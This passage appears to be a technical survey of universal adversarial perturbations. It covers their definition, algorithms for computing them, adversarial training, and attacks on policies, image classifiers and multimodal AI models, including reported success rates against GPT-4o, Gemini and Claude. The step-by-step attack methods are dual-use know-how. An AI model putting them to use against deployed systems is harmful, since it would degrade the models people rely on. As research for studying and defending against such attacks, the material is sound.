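# Universal adversarial perturbations, training against them, and what they do to policies that act over time

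## Background: adversarial examples, adversarial training and policies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person notices little or no difference. Researchers first studied the effect in image recognition and later found it in networks that play video games and steer robots, where the wrong output is an action instead of a label. An attacker usually computes a separate alteration for each image, but a single one, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can work on most images.

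### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and outputs a score for every label in a fixed set. The label with the highest score is the prediction. The scores depend on the network's weights, θ, which training adjusts to reduce the loss L(θ, x, y). This loss measures error, and is small when the network gives the correct label y of image x a high score and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. For each batch of images, training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

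The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the image varying. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, and an attacker can increase the loss by moving each pixel value in the direction given by the sign of its entry.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, and they found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. Random noise is far less harmful, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none correctly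 classified.

The perturbation δ must be limited in size, or the attacker could replace the image with a different one. The limit is called the budget, ε, and the size of δ is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, the attacker can change a mid-grey pixel of 128 to any value from 118 to 138, and can shift every other pixel by up to 10 at the same time. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is 10/255, or about 0.039, which is roughly 4% of the range from black to white.

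The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall change, so the attacker can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels a lot. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for 32-by-32 colour images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Such an image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

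### Three ways to compute a perturbation

The cheapest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

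Goodfellow and colleagues expected such a crude step to work because of how small changes add up in a linear function. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. The limit ε stays fixed as n grows, so thousands of invisible changes together produce a large one. They argued that neural networks, though nonlinear overall, are linear enough for the same effect to occur.

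Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result back into the budget (the operation Π) whenever it strays outside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation the budget allows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images to see how much the starting point matters. The runs found different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence is empirical, and they allowed that isolated, worse perturbations might exist.

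FGSM and PGD fix the size and maximise the damage. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), fixes the damage, a changed label, and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it. The method replaces the classifier near the current image with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With two classes separated by the sign of a function f, each step is

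$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

On the image classifier GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm. FGSM ran ten times faster, but its perturbations had to reach 4.7% of the norm to change most labels.

All three methods need the gradient of the network under attack, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the weights. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on another network and try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often succeeds because networks trained separately on the same task tend to share errors. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, distinguish transferability, where one perturbation works on several networks, from universality, where one perturbation works on many images.

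### Per-input adversarial training

The most durable defence has been to train on the attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on a given image. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Because the maximum is taken inside the average over images, each image gets its own δ. In practice, PGD is used to approximate the maximum.

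Mądry and colleagues applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with seven PGD steps per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. Transfer attacks, which use another network's gradients, were weaker. Under seven-step PGD, accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients, 64.2% with gradients from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy that had no adversarial training.

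The inner loop makes adversarial training slow. Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a weight update. With K steps per update, training takes roughly K + 1 times the usual computation. The perturbations can't be stored for later use because they are fitted to the current weights, which the next update changes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes with the ordinary method and 5,418 minutes with seven PGD steps. The ordinarily trained network correctly classified 95% of clean images and none of the images perturbed by PGD.

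A single FGSM step takes less computation than PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that at this budget a network trained with it overfitted to FGSM's narrow range of perturbations and had no defence against PGD. Shafahi and colleagues instead reduced computation by taking the gradients for weights and pixels from the same backward pass. Their method trains on each batch several times in a row, updating the network and perturbation together, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. With eight repeats, it took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD, about one point above seven-step PGD training, but its clean accuracy was about one point lower. *Fast is better than free* (2020) put the method's training time at over ten hours, for a task that the fastest ordinary training can finish in minutes.

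Results have improved a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under a standard set of four attacks at a budget of 8/255. Adversarially trained models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The average gap is 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models at that budget and 8.5 for models trained on the larger ImageNet dataset.

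### Policies, returns and critics

A classifier handles each image separately, but when a program plays a game or moves a robot arm, each output helps determine the next input.

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Often the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. The observation may leave out part of the state, and the process is then partially observable. A policy maps observations, or their history, to actions or to probabilities over actions. An attacker who perturbs observations changes only what the policy receives, not the state, so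 the ball in the game stays where it was.

The return is the sum of the rewards a policy collects in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Training algorithms commonly use a discounted version, Σₜ γᵗrₜ with γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy, and an action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a. In many algorithms a second network, the critic, learns to estimate value while the policy learns to act. Value can be used to judge how much a mistake matters. In the video game Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way has little effect while the ball is far away but loses a point when it is close.

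*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two main ways to obtain a policy by the feedback they use. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts towards a higher return. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes an early example, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Q from the screen images and scores of seven Atari games and played by taking the action with the highest estimated Q.

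Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to reproduce the expert's action for each recorded observation, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as an ordinary regression problem. Robot arms often learn this way because a person can guide the arm by remote control and nobody has to design a reward. According to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), ACT, a popular cloning method, can work well with as few as 50 demonstrations.

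A cloned policy normally comes without a critic, so an attacker has no ready estimate of which mistakes are harmful. But an early error can carry the robot to a state the demonstrator rarely visited, where, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out, another error is more likely. This can happen without an attacker, and a perturbation can also cause the first error.

### Frame stacking and recurrent memory

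A single screen image from Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. A network can estimate velocity from several frames, so Mnih and colleagues used frame stacking. They shrank each screen to a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels and fed the network the last four together, 28,224 numbers in all. Each frame, along with any perturbation it carries, stays in the input for four successive decisions and then drops out.

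Recurrent memory is the main alternative. The network receives one frame at a time and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) put this kind of memory, an LSTM layer, into DQN. Across nine Atari games, the recurrent and original versions scored about equally well on average, though each did much better than the other on some games. When the screen went blank at random, the recurrent version lost less of its score.

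In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) argue that recurrent networks give a policy some resilience to attack because each decision draws on a whole sequence, which reduces the effect of perturbing one frame. That reasoning does not cover a perturbation present in every frame.

### The first attacks on game-playing policies

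In 2017 Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied FGSM to trained policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They presented the work as the first of its kind, though Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing the weakness in DQN earlier that year. Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C. Because a game frame has no correct label, the attack used the action the policy ranked highest as the label and increased the loss against it.

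In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level out of 255, and storing the image at ordinary 8-bit precision would erase it, so the attacker in this experiment must be able to alter the network's input values directly. The attack tended to harm DQN policies most. Perturbations computed on another policy for the same game were less effective, and even less so when that policy had been trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the return considerably in most games. Each figure is an average over ten episodes, with at most three policies for each pairing of game and algorithm, so the results are stronger evidence for the general finding than for a ranking of the algorithms. The attack also had to compute a new gradient and perturbation for every input the policy received as the game ran.

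## What makes a perturbation universal

An attacker computes a universal perturbation once, in advance, and adds the same array of numbers to every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such perturbations exist for the leading image classifiers of the time.

### A size limit and a fooling probability

Their definition has two parts. Let k(x) be the label that a classifier gives to image x, and let μ be the distribution the images come from, for example natural photographs. A perturbation δ is universal if

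$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\big)\;\ge\;\tau$$

The first condition is the budget. The second requires the predicted label to change for at least a share τ of the images, and the share that actually changes is the fooling ratio. Neither condition uses the correct label y. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted τ high enough to cover "most" images but didn't fix a value, so a universal perturbation doesn't have to work on every image. It is also universal only for a particular distribution, so a perturbation that works on photographs may have no effect on X-rays.

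Per-input attacks differ in the order of the quantifiers:

- Per-input: for most images x, there is a δ within the budget that changes the label of x.
- Universal: there is a δ within the budget that, for most images x, changes the label of x.

A perturbation δ that fools the classifier on many images is also an adversarial perturbation for each of those images, but images that each have an adversarial perturbation may not share one. Suppose a classifier labels a number as positive or negative, the inputs are +1 and −1, and the attacker can shift each input by at most 2. Subtracting 2 flips the first label and adding 2 flips the second, but no single shift flips both, because it would have to be below −1 and above +1. So when Szegedy and colleagues discovered that nearly every image has its own adversarial perturbation, it remained open whether one perturbation could fool the classifier on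 most of them.

### The ImageNet experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they computed a perturbation from 10,000 training images, about ten for each of the 1,000 classes, and added it to the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to compute it. They limited the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm to 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and, in separate experiments, its ℓ2 norm to 2,000, about 4% of the ℓ2 norm of an average image. They also tested each ℓ∞ perturbation on the other five networks.

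| Network | Fooling ratio, ℓ∞ budget 10 | Fooling ratio, ℓ2 budget 2,000 | The ℓ∞ perturbation on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

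The fooling ratios on the validation images were within 2.5 percentage points of those on the 10,000 images used to compute the perturbations, so the perturbations generalized to new images. A perturbation's direction mattered far more than its size, as it does for per-input attacks. Random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on about 10% of images, while the universal perturbation of the same norm fooled it on 85%. The ranking of the networks depends on the norm. VGG-16 was among the hardest to fool under the ℓ∞ budget and the easiest under the ℓ2 budget, so these figures are a poor guide to which architecture is safer.

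Perturbations transferred best between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Of the six perturbations, the one made on VGG-19 had the lowest fooling rate on its own network, but it was among the most effective on the other five, fooling each on more than 53% of images. An attacker without the target's weights would therefore do badly to choose a source network by how often its perturbation fools that same network.

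Perturbations computed from a small sample of images also worked on new images. One computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

A single network can also have many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on GoogLeNet five times, shuffling the images each time, and got five perturbations that looked similar but pointed in very different directions. The normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Training a network to ignore one of them therefore leaves it vulnerable to the others.

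The wrong labels had little variety. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all pointed to one label. Nobody had chosen these dominant labels in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that they occupy large regions of image space, so a push in a fixed direction is likely to move an image into one of those regions.

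### The linear case: a change of biases

Linear classifiers have dominant labels too, and for them the reason is easy to work out. A linear classifier computes the score of each class i as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the bias:

$$f_i(x) = w_i\cdot x + b_i$$

Adding δ to the input gives

$$f_i(x+\delta) = w_i\cdot x + \big(b_i + w_i\cdot\delta\big)$$

The extra term, cᵢ = wᵢ·δ, does not depend on x, so adding δ to every image has the same effect as adding each cᵢ to the corresponding bias.

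The perturbation can move an image from class i to class j only if cⱼ is larger than cᵢ, because the image had the higher score for i before the change and has the higher score for j after it. Images already in the class with the largest constant therefore keep their label, however large the perturbation is.

In an example with two pixels and three classes, the weights are (2, −1) for class A, (1, 0) for class B and (−1, 1) for class C, and all biases are zero. For every image, the perturbation δ = (1, −1) adds 3 to A's score, adds 1 to B's and subtracts 2 from C's.

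| Input | Scores for A, B, C before | Label before | Scores for A, B, C after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 8, 5, −3 | A | 11, 6, −5 | A |
| (4, 5) | 3, 4, 1 | B | 6, 5, −1 | A |
| (2, 5) | −1, 2, 3 | C | 2, 3, 1 | B |
| (1, 9) | −7, 1, 8 | C | −4, 2, 6 | C |

Two of the four labels change. With a perturbation five times as large, the constants are 15, 5 and −10, and all four inputs are classified as A. The first was already in class A, so it does not count as fooled.

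The fooling ratio of a linear classifier thus cannot exceed 1 minus the share of inputs that it already assigns to the favoured class. If K classes have equal shares, the cap is 1 − 1/K. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) gives the example of two balanced classes, where one vector can fool at most half of the points. The cap is 67% for three classes and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where it is too high to be a practical limit. If the shares are unequal, the attacker does best to favour the rarest class, provided the weights allow a δ that raises that class's score more than any other's.

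Deep networks are not bound by this cap. For example, if a classifier labels a number by whether its whole-number part is odd or even, adding 1 changes every label. But the dominant labels in GoogLeNet look much like the linear pattern, and results from medical imaging, where models often have few outputs, are compatible with it. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, found universal perturbations for networks that diagnose skin cancer, diabetic retinopathy and pneumonia. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, perturbations with a relative size of 4% in both tasks fooled the models on about 80% of skin-lesion images and about 50% of chest X-rays. The X-ray figure is what the cap would give for two balanced classes. The comparison is weak evidence, because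 the two tasks differ in many ways besides the number of classes.

A model with few outputs can fail completely even when the fooling ratio is modest. If a two-class model normally gives each answer half the time, a perturbation that makes it give the same answer to every input has a fooling ratio of only 50%, even though the output no longer depends on the input.

### Fooling ratio and attacked accuracy

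The fooling ratio compares the network's prediction on the perturbed image with its prediction on the clean one, while attacked accuracy compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the correct label. The two measures can differ because the network also misclassifies some clean images.

Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 clean images correctly, and a perturbation changes 60 of its predictions. Of these, 40 go from right to wrong, 15 from one wrong label to another, and 5 from wrong to right. The fooling ratio is 60%, and attacked accuracy is 70 − 40 + 5 = 35%. The same fooling ratio could produce a different accuracy if the mix of changes were different. Accuracy would fall to 10% if all 60 changes affected correctly classified images, but would stay at 70% if 30 changes corrected mistakes and 30 introduced new ones.

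The fooling ratio is useful to an attacker, who can measure it on unlabelled images. It is less suitable for judging a defence, because a useless network that gives every image the same label has a fooling ratio of zero. Attacked accuracy can be low simply because the network is poor, even when the perturbation does nothing, so it has to be read alongside clean accuracy.

The first outcome above can also be reported as an accuracy drop of 35 percentage points, a relative accuracy loss of 50%, or an error rate of 65%. Papers use "attack success rate" for several of these measures, so the figures for newer models require some care.

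### Results on newer models

All six networks in the 2016 experiment date from 2015 or earlier, but research on universal perturbations still relies on them. For example, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses AlexNet, GoogLeNet, two VGG networks and ResNet-152 as its main targets. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reached an average fooling ratio of 95.9% on the same five networks at a budget of 10/255, compared with 82.5% for the 2016 method.

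The gain was much larger with little data. From 500 images, their perturbations fooled each of the five networks on at least 83.9% of the validation set. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the 2016 method on 500 images, it fooled GoogLeNet on only 15.9%, about half the original figure. The method's low result with few images evidently had more to do with the algorithm than with the amount of data.

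Vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and learn how the tiles relate, have since replaced convolutional networks like these in many systems. Perturbations transfer unevenly between the two families. Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed perturbations on four transformers and tested them on the five older networks, with average fooling ratios between 39.5% and 54.6%. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several recent studies in which perturbations designed for convolutional networks had limited success on transformers.

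Many recent models combine a language model with an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed one perturbation with a budget of 12/255 using a pool of 64 CLIP encoders, then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool. The nine encoders lost an average of 75.6% of their clean accuracy across eight datasets, and 63.4% on ImageNet. With a single encoder in place of the pool, the average loss was 48.4%.

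The same perturbation also worsened the image captions and question answers of four open vision-language models, although it was not designed to affect either task. The relative loss ranged from 4% to 67% depending on the model and the task. All of these figures are relative losses, so they are not directly comparable to the fooling ratios from 2016.

Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, attacked models that take several images in one query. They computed two fixed perturbations on one open model, also at 12/255, and added them to two of the images, leaving any others clean. The average success rate across seven models and five benchmarks was 75.8%. They counted every wrong output as a success, so the rate includes questions that a model would have failed without the attack. The rate ranged from 59.7% on the benchmark NLVR2 to 85.7% on BLINK, and some of that difference may come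 from the difficulty of the questions.

Commercial models, whose weights are secret, are also vulnerable. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took on the harder task of making a model describe any image as if it were a particular target image. They computed one perturbation per target on open encoders, with a budget of 16/255, and tested it on images not used to compute it. It succeeded on 61.7% of these images with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. Newer releases have since replaced the versions tested.

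They set a low threshold for success, counting any attack where the descriptions of the perturbed image and of the target had a similarity score above 0.3. Under a stricter test that required all three of the target's keywords to appear in the description, the success rate on GPT-4o was 9.9%. *VisInject* (2026) similarly argues that the reported success rates of 60% to 80% for attacks meant to deliver a chosen text mix outputs that merely changed with outputs that contained the attacker's text.

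### Related attacks

An adversarial patch replaces part of the image instead of adding a faint change to all of it. The patch's area is limited, but the attacker can use any colours within it. Even in a linear classifier, the effect of a patch depends on the image. The patch adds a constant to each score, as a change of biases would, but it also removes whatever the covered pixels contributed.

A patch can still be universal in that one pattern works in many scenes. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), the pattern covers a sphere that the attacker places in a robot's workspace. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal pattern for models that interpret infrared images. The defences also differ. Ishmam and colleagues point out that PatchCleanser, which masks areas of the image to cover up a patch, does not apply to perturbations like theirs, which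 do not depend on a visible patch.

Class-specific perturbations use one δ for all images of a class, so they lie between the per-input and the universal kind. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) calculated them directly from the network's weights, without any images, and fooled ImageNet networks on 34% to 51% of inputs at a budget of 10/255. The attacker has to know the class of each clean image to pick the right perturbation, but the linear cap no longer applies, because images of the class that one perturbation favours can receive a different one. Fooling ratios varied widely between classes. On VGG-16 the average was 46%, but 77 classes were below 20% and 37 were above 80%.

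An attacker can also add a single δ to every image but aim to harm only some classes, so that the failure is less conspicuous. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tried to harm five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A small residual network's accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on those five and by 10 points on the rest. They acknowledged that such an attack is not strictly universal, but kept the name because the perturbation is added to every image.

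A backdoor trigger is also one fixed pattern that causes errors on many inputs, but the attacker plants it during training, typically by adding the pattern to some training images and giving them a wrong label, so that the network learns to respond to it. An attacker can find a universal perturbation without altering the training, because it exploits a weakness already present in a network trained normally on clean data.

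Some authors use "universal" more loosely. *VisInject* examines attacks that reuse one altered image with many text prompts, so the perturbation is universal across prompts but need not work on another image.

Lu and colleagues found that transfer across models does not imply transfer across images. FOA-Attack, a per-input method that also computes its perturbations on open encoders, succeeded against GPT-4o on 93.0% of the images for which it had computed them. When Lu and colleagues added the same perturbations to new images, the success rate fell to 3.3%. Their own method's success rate on new images rose from 9.0% when it learned from two images to 61.7% when it learned from twenty.

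## How universal perturbations are computed

### The original algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbations out of per-input ones. Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and a set of images, which it visits one at a time:

1. Add the current δ to the image. If this already changes the network's label, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push r that takes the perturbed image across the decision boundary.
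3. Replace δ with δ + r.
4. If the new δ exceeds the budget, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest vector inside the budget.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is the same clipping as in PGD, while with an ℓ2 budget it shrinks the whole vector without changing its direction. The algorithm makes further passes through the images until the fooling ratio on them reaches a chosen target. The perturbation only has to fit the budget, so the algorithm does not search for the smallest one.

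The algorithm is slow because DeepFool is iterative and needs new gradients at every step. It also has to process the images one at a time, since each update starts from the δ obtained after the previous image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, note that the number of iterations therefore grows in proportion to the number of images.

The passes are also not guaranteed to end, because a push that flips one image can undo an earlier flip, and the projection can remove part of any push. This happens with the earlier classifier that labels a number by its sign, when the inputs are +1 and −1. The first push moves δ to just below −1, which flips the first input. Flipping the second input requires moving δ to just above +1, which restores the first input's label. δ then swings between the two values, so the fooling ratio stays at 50% and the algorithm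 never reaches a target of 80%. A variant by Dai and Shu, described by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, reduces such conflicts by choosing a push that points in a similar direction to the last one, even if it is not the smallest. It improved the fooling rate by 9%.

### Maximising an average loss

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, dropped DeepFool and wrote the search as a single optimization problem over N training images:

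$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\big\{L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i),\,\beta\big\}$$

Here L is the ordinary training loss, and β caps what any one image can contribute. To solve the problem, the attacker adds the same δ to a batch of images, averages their gradients, takes a step that raises the loss, and projects δ back into the budget. With sign steps, this is PGD with the gradient averaged over a batch. Each step takes one forward and backward pass for the whole batch.

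The cap is needed because the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it grows without bound as p approaches zero. Suppose an attacker has to choose between two perturbations of a ten-class network, judging them on two images:

| | Loss on image 1 | Loss on image 2 | Average loss | Average with β = 9 | Images fooled |
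|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 30 | 0.1 | 15.05 | 4.55 | 1 |
| Perturbation B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A loss of 5 means that the correct label gets a probability of 0.7%, so B fools the network on both images. Under A, the network still gives the second image's correct label a probability of 90%. The plain average ranks A far above B because of one image that the network was already getting wrong, while the capped average ranks B higher. The cap also affects the search, because an image whose loss is above β has a gradient of zero, so only the other images determine the next steps.

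A capped loss only approximates the number of errors. If B's losses were 3 each, B would still fool the network on both images, but the capped average would favour A again. Even so, when Shafahi and colleagues attacked the ImageNet network Inception-V3 using five random subsets of the training data, the attack did more damage with a cap of β = 9 than with no cap.

They then compared the two methods on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with ten passes each and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. They measured accuracy on validation images that neither method had used.

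| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, DeepFool-based method | Attacked accuracy, gradient method | Time, DeepFool-based method | Time, gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% | 9,856 s | 482 s |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 6,076 s | 953 s |

The gradient method was about twenty times faster on the first network and six times faster on the second. The older method may need more than ten passes to find its strongest perturbation, so the table is a fair guide to computation time but not to the strongest perturbation each method can find. On CIFAR-10 the difference in damage was smaller: accuracy under attack was 13.9% against 20.0% at a budget of 8.

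The step rule also affects how much a perturbation reduces accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues tried four rules on a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6%, while sign steps, momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) and Adam (which adapts the step size for each pixel) each reduced it to between 13% and 14%. Stochastic gradient methods have convergence guarantees when the step size shrinks over time, which Shafahi and colleagues consider an advantage over the older algorithm. However, their ImageNet attacks used sign steps of a fixed size, which the standard guarantee doesn't cover. Each update takes little enough computation to run during network training, and they later used it this way for defence.

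### Noisy gradients and transfer

Sign steps ignore how large each entry of the gradient is, and this can cancel useful information when successive batches disagree. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, give an example with four pixel values:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
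| Gradient from the first batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient from the second batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign of the summed gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pixels 1 and 4 have by far the largest gradients, yet two separate sign steps leave them where they started. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but Liu and colleagues found that very large ones make the perturbation work less well on new images and networks. Their method keeps the batches small, takes a series of trial steps on a temporary copy of δ, adds up the gradients from those steps, and uses the sum to take one sign step on the real δ.

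With perturbations computed on VGG-16, this raised the average fooling ratio across five networks, including VGG-16, from 62.1% to 68.2%. The gain was larger when the attacker had only 500 images. In that setting, perturbations fooled the network they were computed on for 78.6% of images on average, up from 63.0%. Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement, because the same trial steps did much worse when the method kept their result directly instead of summing the gradients.

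A perturbation fitted closely to one set of weights may exploit quirks that other networks lack, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues vary the network during the attack. For each batch, their method first moves the weights a short distance so that the network classifies the clean images with more confidence. It then alters the images to raise that confidence further, and updates δ against the altered weights and images, which are harder to attack. The method resets the weights before the next batch and allows larger changes to the weights and images on each successive pass.

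With 500 images, this method beat that of Liu and colleagues by 12.1 percentage points, averaged over five source networks and five targets. With 10,000 images, the lead shrank to 2.8 points. On VGG-16 the computation took 141 minutes, compared with 89 for Liu and colleagues' method and 28 for plain stochastic gradients. Zhang, Xu and colleagues regard the extra time as negligible because the attacker runs the computation only once. The advantage also largely disappeared against a defence that adds noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model, where all three methods had average fooling ratios between 37.8% and 39.7%.

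Fooling ratios on the network used to compute the perturbation have little room left to improve. Liu and colleagues reported an average of 95.93% on the five standard networks in 2023, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported no higher figure in 2025. Recent progress has been in transferring perturbations to other networks and in computing them from few images.

The same is true of attacks on models that combine images with language. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), Lu and colleagues compute a perturbation on a single public CLIP encoder. Before each gradient step, their method randomly rotates, scales, shifts and flips the perturbed image and covers parts of it with rectangles, so that the perturbation cannot rely on local detail. The method also compares the perturbed image with several views of the target image, and starts each new perturbation from one learned across many targets.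 On new images, its success rate was higher than that of the strongest earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points against GPT-4o and 19.9 points against Gemini 2.0. The attacker does not need to know the user's question in advance either. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that an attacker can optimise one pattern to work across many prompts and tasks.

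### Attacks without training images

An attacker may have a network's weights but none of the images it was trained on. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, feed the perturbation to the network on its own and minimise

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|\ell_i(\delta)\|_2$$

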